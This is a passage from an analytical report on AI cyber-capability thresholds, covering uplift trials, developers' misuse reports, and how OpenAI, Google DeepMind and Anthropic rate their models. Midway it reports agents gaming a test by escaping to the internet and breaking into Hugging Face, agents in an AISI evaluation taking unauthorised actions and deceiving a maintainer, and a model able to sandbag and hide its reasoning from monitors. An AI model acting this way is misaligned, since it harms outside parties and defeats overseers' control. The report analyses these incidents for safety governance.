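| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | Assistant built into analysis software | Novices' rate of understanding rose about 98% (p = 0.03); no significant change for experts |
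| Aguirre and colleagues | 157, novices and technical people | Leading models of 2025 | On the easiest attack, completion rose 18 points for novices and 5 for technical people; estimates generally not significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 40, in 20 matched pairs | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, run as an agent | Average score of 66, against 27 without AI (p < 0.001) |

Meta's trial is now mainly of historical interest because the model is so old. Its design was also awkward, because every participant spent an hour on one challenge without the model and then an hour on another with it. The first hour's practice would make the model look more useful. Some participants were short of time or reluctant to interrupt the model's answers, which would make it look less useful. If half the participants had used the model first, Meta could have separated its effect from the effect of practice.

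Basque and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of two programs each person would analyse with AI. They scored how well participants understood each program and divided the score by the time taken. With AI, novices' rates were statistically indistinguishable from experts', although a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. Experts became much faster on some standard algorithms but slower on some custom ones. The assistant did worst at finding vulnerabilities, the part of the work closest to an attack. Three people reported a nonexistent flaw that the assistant had suggested, and participants who used its vulnerability-finding feature more tended to understand the program less. The feature may not have caused all of that difference, because people who were already struggling may have been more likely to use it.

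In the RAND trial, almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about uplift on difficult operations. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because AI seemed to give people the basic skills and motivation to continue. A criminal who is already determined to attack may need less motivation, so some of this uplift may not carry over to real attacks.

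Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. These comparisons leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their slow times would have raised the AI group's average and made the model look less helpful than it was.

The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift with safeguards on, which is useful for judging a released product but makes the result hard to compare with tests run without them.

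### How quickly a trial dates

RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and its results were published on 28 May. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code could solve every one of the same challenges in under an hour, compared with the eight hours RAND's human participants were given, at a total cost of less than $20.

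This rerun had no new participants, but the researchers used simple prompts that required no real security knowledge, so a beginner who could install the software could probably have done the same. In one case, an agent built on progress that a different model had left behind, which saved it time and money. The rerun used newer models and ran them as agents, whereas people in the original trial had used chatbots, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

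If an agent can complete a whole task from a simple request, testing the agent alone is a fair guide to what a novice could achieve with it. Trials with people are more informative when the agent can't finish alone, as in the study by Yu and colleagues. Their participants had eight hours to find weaknesses in a network and could reach only its outer zone directly. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got results on internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without it. With so few people, the true difference could be from about 20 to 70 percentage points, but even 20 would be substantial.

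The agent working alone scored 76, more than the average for either group, but it never got beyond the outer zone, as 65% of the people using it did. Comparing scores alone could therefore hide what people added. The 20 people using the agent intervened 1,131 times, most often to choose its next step, and it changed direction after well over a third of those instructions. However, Yu and colleagues used a single unaided run for comparison, and even an agent with a 65% chance of getting inside would fail in about a third of such runs. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that people helped the agent, although it is strong evidence that they benefited from using it.

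All four trials compare people using AI with people using none. This comparison fits Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI. It doesn't measure how much a new model adds to the AI that attackers already have, which Amazon's threshold may require.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

The first three trials suggest that novices gain more, although only Basque and colleagues found a significant effect. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the opposite pattern from a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams with agents did considerably better than those without, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

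In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a researcher with no hacking experience solved four of five competition challenges with an agent. But this researcher had a background in systems engineering, and one case can't show how often other novices would succeed.

The results may conflict because chatbots mainly supply knowledge, which novices lack and experts have, while agents do more for people who can check their work and redirect them. The frequent interventions in the trial by Yu and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly. If it is right, which users gain most could change as agents need less direction, and until then a threshold that mentions only novices could miss much of the uplift.

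### What misuse reports add

Trials use volunteers and artificial targets. Developers' threat reports describe real attackers, but they have no comparison group.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to ITPro, the least-skilled attackers used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Attackers most often used AI to prepare attacks, but Anthropic found that they also used it in the later, more complex stages. It concluded that higher-risk attackers now stand out more by how they coordinate an operation than by their technical skill.

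The small gap in techniques suggests that AI has given beginners a range of methods that once took experience to learn. But the comparison doesn't include the same people working without AI, so the gap may already have been small. The count of techniques also doesn't show whether they worked. And Anthropic may be less likely to notice a beginner who tries only one or two simple techniques, which would raise the average number of techniques among the beginners it bans.

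Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced exploits, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. According to CyberScoop's summary, the findings show that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals.

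A list of disrupted operations can't support that conclusion. To show that the advantage has gone, Anthropic would need to know how often states and lone criminals succeed against similar targets. The undergraduates are still interesting because they resemble the undergraduate-level attacker in Amazon's threshold. But some undergraduates are excellent hackers, and we don't know from this case what these students could have done without Claude. For skilled groups, the best-documented gain is saved labour, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

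Threat reports also leave out attackers the developer didn't catch. Suppose 500 skilled and 500 unskilled attackers misuse a model, and the developer detects 20% of the skilled attackers and 80% of the unskilled. It would report 100 skilled attackers and 400 unskilled ones, and readers might wrongly conclude that the model mainly attracts beginners. Attackers who run downloadable models on their own machines wouldn't appear in the developer's records.

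Government-backed assessments have similar limits. TechInformed quotes the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report as finding that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", a statement that was out of date by July. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, responded to the finding by saying that the lack of reported attacks didn't remove the risk, because attackers were already using AI to find flaws and develop exploits with less expertise.

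### The Hugging Face incident

That month Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agents were the OpenAI models mentioned at the start. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

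According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They got onto the internet, shared discoveries with agents that were supposed to be working separately, and broke into Hugging Face in search of solutions. Most already had the correct answer but expected a further check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

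The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. OpenAI quarantined the internal research model that was mainly responsible and paused some of its training for two weeks.

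Unlike the published cyber ranges, Hugging Face had defenders who could respond. The agents first ran code on its servers on Saturday 11 July and had spread across several clusters by the time the company detected and stopped them the following week. OpenAI (2026) adds that its models found new ways into real systems without the source code access that Astra had in its expert-led tests. The incident is good evidence that agents can do serious damage before a competent security team stops them. It doesn't provide a success rate, because it involved one company and agents that used an exceptional amount of computation.

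### The AISI incident

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the evaluation mentioned earlier, in which agents used their internet access against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive one of its maintainers, who refused the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

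The agents had internet access by design, so they didn't have to escape from anything. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. The error only partly explains the agents' behaviour, because some did the same with correct instructions. AISI isn't certain when the agents recognised that their actions affected the real world.

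AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the activity came from one agent, and later agents reused accounts and other material it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

### Harm without a malicious user

Nobody at OpenAI or AISI wanted to attack these outside systems. A threshold worded only as uplift to attackers doesn't cover such a case, because there is no attacker whose results with and without the model could be compared. OpenAI's cyber levels and Meta's first two outcomes fit better, since they describe what a model can do without requiring anyone to intend harm. In September, OpenAI said its safeguards for Astra had to cover severe cyber harm from both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

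A developer could reasonably cover the second route elsewhere in its framework. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. But both incidents happened during testing, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release, so an assessment made only before release would have missed it.

A model's capability also doesn't determine how likely it is to attack something unprompted. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test where models could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs. Astra never did, although it is much better at cyberattack. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make Astra safer, so its good behaviour in a similar test is weaker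 evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. None of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion had reached OpenAI's Critical level, so a model doesn't have to cross the highest threshold to cause this kind of harm.

Agents can also act outside their authorised targets while a well-meaning person is supervising them. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with the agent went outside the authorised targets at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. The group with the agent took 505 such actions and the other group took eight. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but even without them the problem was much more common among people using the agent. The agent made 73 such attempts when it worked alone, more than most of the people using it, so supervision may have reduced the problem without preventing it. The trial took place on a test network,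 but on a real one some of those actions could have reached machines whose owners had never agreed to a test.

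## How a developer decides that a threshold has been reached

Cyber thresholds use words such as "hardened" and "severe", but test results aren't expressed in those terms. Someone at the company has to judge what the scores imply about real attacks and decide whether the model has reached the threshold. They also have to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is near a threshold.

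### From scores to a judgement

For Astra, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with tests led by its own experts and tests by Irregular. The benchmarks compare Astra with earlier models, the expert-led tests show what it can do to real products, and Irregular's work provides an outside check. The results don't produce a single number, so people at OpenAI had to weigh them. Google DeepMind also uses several kinds of evidence and concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

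In OpenAI's system card for Astra, the company's reasoning is easier to follow for biology than for cyber. Several biological tests have an "indicative threshold", a score that would suggest the model had reached the level in question. On one test for the Critical level, the indicative threshold is 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528. OpenAI admits that these thresholds are hard to set, and it based several of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. But readers can use them to see what result would have counted against the company's conclusion. The card gives no indicative thresholds for the cyber tests, only the results and OpenAI's statement that it believes Astra meets the Critical threshold.

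A high score is usually better evidence than a low one. If a model breaks into a real browser and evaluators confirm that it didn't cheat, they have shown that it can do so. A failure may only reflect poor elicitation or a model holding back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that in tests that pushed the model to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't weaken the Critical rating, because underperformance would only make a model look safer than it is. It is a bigger problem for any later finding that a similar model is below a threshold.

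In 2024, AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, which is a case that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. This case is fairly easy to make when a model fails simple tasks, but when a model passes nearly every test, the developer has to argue that the few remaining failures reflect real limits of the model and that attackers couldn't overcome them with more effort.

### How much evidence is enough

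A developer that acts only when a model "has reached" a threshold needs positive evidence of the capability. If it acts whenever it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold, a gap in its tests is enough to trigger action. It can also treat a model as having reached the threshold without determining whether it has, so that the safeguards are ready whatever the test results.

Whether a developer should protect a model as if it had reached the threshold depends on the probability *p* that it has and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Protection is worthwhile when *p* times the harm from a missed danger is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm from a false alarm. If a missed danger would be 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever *p* is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes would be equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%. A developer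 that put the probability at 30% would act in the first case but not in the second.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is consistent with a low probability cut-off, but taken literally it would apply to almost any capable model. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI doesn't say how unlikely Critical capability would have to be before the company would rule it out.

In cyber, false alarms deprive defenders of a tool they need. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

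### OpenAI's decisions, December 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI used all three standards within ten months. On 10 December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It based this on the rapid rise in its models' capture-the-flag scores, not on a finding about any particular model. Planning this far ahead gave it time for work that can't be done in the week before a release, such as the trusted access programme for defenders and the advisory council of security practitioners that it announced.

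In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. With this wording, OpenAI committed to the safeguards without claiming that the model could remove the bottlenecks that define the level. The difference hardly matters to users, but it matters more to outsiders who want to use the rating as evidence, because a strong suspicion and a firm finding would both lead to the same rating.

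On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessment. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Automated monitors would read the model's reasoning during all its work as an agent, including in training, and trigger a security response if they detected something risky. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

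A finding that Astra had reached Critical would have triggered the *Preparedness Framework*'s guideline to halt development. OpenAI instead only slowed Astra's development. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

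A critic could say that the cautious wording of 7 August let OpenAI continue work that a finding that the model "has reached" the threshold would have stopped. OpenAI could reply that the guideline allows development to resume once the safeguards exist, and that it restarted the large run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The published dates do not make clear whether a firmer finding in August would have led to a longer pause.

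On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, its highest warning level, and on 3 September it released the model. OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards since at least 7 August, and it said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to do so. The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

### Which condition Astra met

OpenAI didn't say which of the two Critical conditions, either of which would be enough, Astra had met. Its September summary of the threshold paraphrases the first condition, which covers zero-days, and most of its evidence was about that condition too.

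There was much less evidence for the second condition, which requires "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios came closest, but they are simulations, and none of Irregular's tests showed success against a fully hardened target. If this had been the only condition, the evidence published in September would have supported "cannot rule out" better than "meets".

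AISI's December results on the Zero Energy range help to fill this gap, because the models had only an objective and no planted route to follow. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That seems right, though the setup error and the lack of defenders make the perfect success rate weaker evidence. The result came three months after OpenAI's decision, so it wasn't a reason for the rating.

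Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the result is weak evidence about the risk from the public version, because AISI had switched off the safeguards. This doesn't undermine the rating, since a capability threshold concerns what a model can do before the developer restrains it.

### The safeguards that followed

In planning Astra's safeguards against malicious users, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios:

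- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers that check the conversation and can block an answer, and it applies a stricter version of the rules to accounts that look risky.

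OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place. Four outside companies also searched and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a successful search would be, because the companies may have missed some jailbreaks, just as a low score on a capability test is weaker evidence than a high one because the testers may have missed some of what the model can do.

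Only vetted defenders can use the most sensitive abilities, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. When OpenAI tested requests to write them, ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of the requests and Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. The restriction therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks who is in the programme. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers taking over trusted accounts.

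To guard against unauthorised actions by Astra, OpenAI relies mainly on training, backed by monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. The monitors run while the model works rather than approving each step first, so OpenAI accepts that harm can occur before they intervene. They also can't pause some API conversations. Astra's reasoning is less informative to them than its predecessor's, because Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information.

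OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting limits. But on 28 September AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two findings come from different tests and may both be correct. AISI's result illustrates a warning OpenAI had already added to its system card, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

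### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind adds a step before the decision by setting alert thresholds below the critical level. How far below they need to be depends on how fast models improve between full assessments. Suppose the critical level corresponded to a time horizon of eight hours, and full assessments were six months apart. If horizons doubled every eight months, an alert at 4.8 hours would be just early enough. If they doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, the alert would have to come at 3.3 hours. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alerts if progress makes the safety buffer too small.

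The alert is a precaution, but the decision that follows depends more on whether the model has actually reached the threshold. If the assessment indicates that a model has not reached a critical level, Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable for both development and release. It uses a different standard for models that might escape oversight, which meet the threshold if the company "cannot rule out" a significant loss of human control. The burden of proof therefore varies by risk within the same framework. For cyber, uncertainty leads to more analysis but doesn't automatically count against the model.

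Once a model reaches the cyber level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it externally. It doesn't require these deployment safeguards for internal use or further development, whereas OpenAI's Critical level applies during development. Google DeepMind's cyber level covers misuse by people, and the company thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with insiders. An incident like the one at Hugging Face, in which no person intended an attack, would have to come under its separate levels for misalignment.

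### Mythos Preview, withheld without a threshold

Anthropic restricted a model because of its cyber abilities, although no threshold required it to. In April 2026, it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and would let only selected partners, which maintain important software, use it for cybersecurity work. The main reason it gave was the model's ability to find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

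For the first time, Anthropic also held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use, because it was worried about damage to its own systems. Staff then used an early version for six weeks before the public announcement.

Reaching a cyber threshold does not by itself determine whether a developer releases a model. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest cyber level and released it broadly two days later, with safeguards. Anthropic, whose policy had no cyber threshold, kept Mythos Preview from the public. Both decisions are defensible, since OpenAI had built its safeguards first and Anthropic said it still needed to develop safeguards for later models. But a company that withholds a model at its own discretion can also decide to release it, and a threshold gives outsiders something to compare that decision with.

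### One set of evidence, three wordings

Suppose three companies each had a model that matched two of Astra's test results. In the range result, the model gained administrative control of Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs. In the zero-day result, it found and exploited unknown flaws in one hardened browser and one hardened operating-system kernel, without expert guidance. The middle columns of the table are an interpretation of each company's text, and the last column gives the company's own conclusion.

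| Threshold | Range result | Zero-day result | Company's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Critical | Meets the second condition if the network was "hardened" and the strategy "novel" | Meets the first condition if two products are "many" and "critical" | Astra meets the level |
| Google DeepMind Cyber uplift 1 | Unclear without an estimate of harm | Unclear without an estimate of harm | No rating of Astra, since the framework covers Google's own models |
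| Anthropic compliance Tier 2 | Meets the autonomy part, at least from inside a network; novelty is arguable | Shows autonomy in one stage of an attack; probably not "novel" | No rating of Astra; Mythos 5.1 is in Tier 1 |

For OpenAI, the range result is evidence for Critical if Zero Energy was "hardened", but supports High if its missing updates and protections made it only "reasonably hardened". The zero-day result also requires an inference, from two products to many. OpenAI based that inference partly on its other tests, including Irregular's finding that Astra could exploit high-impact flaws "across a range of targets". A stricter reader could have stayed at "cannot rule out". That would probably have changed the label more than the response, since OpenAI was already preparing safeguards for a Critical model.

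Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm either result implies. Suppose criminals make 10,000 serious attempts a year on company networks, each success costs the victim $2 million, and 1% of attempts succeed today. If the model raised the success rate to 3%, the additional harm would be $400 million a year. At 10%, it would be $1.8 billion. The company can't determine which figure is closer from tests on a range without defenders, and it hasn't stated in its framework whether either would be "severe".

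Judging by its rating of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic doesn't count exploiting a new flaw as novel in itself. By that standard, a model with the zero-day result that helped put Astra at OpenAI's top level might still fall in Anthropic's lower tier. The range result might count more toward the higher tier, because the models built their own tools and tested their own hypotheses. But Anthropic hasn't published a rating of Astra and might interpret its own wording differently.

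### Developers as their own judges

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation about the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether they are sufficient. Both use an internal report, and the public sees a summary of it. Anthropic requires independent review of a risk report only if the model is highly capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. GovAI's analysis calls this "grading its own homework". Google DeepMind gives the least detail about its process. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the governance section doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

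A company may judge its model to be below a threshold because crossing it would delay a profitable release. Astra is some evidence against this, since OpenAI declared the highest level itself and published Irregular's less alarming finding about hardened targets alongside its own. But the declaration delayed the release by only weeks, and it also showed customers that the model was exceptionally capable. A case in which an honest rating meant cancelling a release would better test whether companies can be trusted to judge their own models.

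Developers can also reply that outsiders already check their work. AISI's range tests of Astra are a strong example, because AISI is a government body and built the range itself. However, it published the results after the model was on sale. An outside test can correct a company's rating at any time, but it can prevent harm from a release only if it is done before the release and somebody has the authority to act on it.

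The US government's role in 2026 included taking part in such testing. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Anthropic let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview and used their results in its risk assessment. OpenAI promised in August to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing Astra. In these statements, neither company names a US agency or says what any agency found, so outsiders can't tell how much the government's tests influenced either release.

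In its policy paper on cyber defence, OpenAI calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Under this approach, the government would learn of the danger only after the company had recognised it.

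### Levels that change as models approach them

Another objection is that companies can rewrite a threshold before a model reaches it. Anthropic's timing invites suspicion. According to GovAI, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the earlier reference to cyber operations, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic made the first version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on the same day.

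The coincidence is less damning than it looks, because the old policy only listed cyber operations for investigation and wouldn't have obliged Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic withheld it anyway. More importantly, version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. GovAI's analysts first criticized the new version but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow.

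Anthropic also argued that the old commitment distorted its judgement. Reaching a higher level would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Any threshold has this problem. Stricter requirements for models that cross it protect the public more if the company is honest, but they also make it more tempting to find a reason why a model is still below it.

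OpenAI's case doesn't fit the objection. It rated Astra against wording from April 2025 and announced a revision of the framework only after Astra was at or near the top level. Whether the revision makes the requirements stricter or weaker will be better evidence for or against the objection than the fact that OpenAI is revising them.

### Rivals' releases and open-weight models

A company can also keep its threshold but relax its response because a competitor has released something similar, as Google DeepMind's framework allows. Anthropic's first policy allowed something like this only in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. GovAI explains that since February 2026, Anthropic has started from a lower level of protection and will strengthen it if other companies strengthen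 theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models. Either model would add $10 billion of harm if it were the only one available, but only $1 billion if the other were already public. Once the first company has released its model, the second can truthfully say that its release adds little. If each expects the other to release first, each may count only $1 billion of harm, although the two releases together add $11 billion.

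The reply is that the second company can't undo the first release. By holding back, it would prevent only the last $1 billion of harm and might deprive defenders of a useful tool. This argument is reasonable when the rival model is already available, the case Google DeepMind describes, but much weaker when the rival model is only expected. Anthropic now requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a risk report if a decision to proceed relies partly on such reasoning. This makes the argument harder to use casually, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

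Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem more urgent, because their developers can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed as well on single tasks as a closed model from February, and as well on simulated networks as one from the previous November. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

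The models' built-in refusals gave little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. A full-length run of V4-Pro on a simulated network cost about $1.19 at the developer's prices, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, though V4-Pro got less far.

If the same lag applied, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and an equivalent of Astra would be due between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection because its results don't show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April. Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it was still behind the leading American closed models.

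Withholding a model or restricting its use gives defenders with early access a few months to find and repair flaws before an equally capable open-weight model exists, though the length of this lag is uncertain. A few months may be long enough for a browser that updates itself, but owners of older equipment may need much longer. Once the open-weight model exists, a closed model with good safeguards adds little risk by Google DeepMind's reasoning, even if it is well above the threshold.
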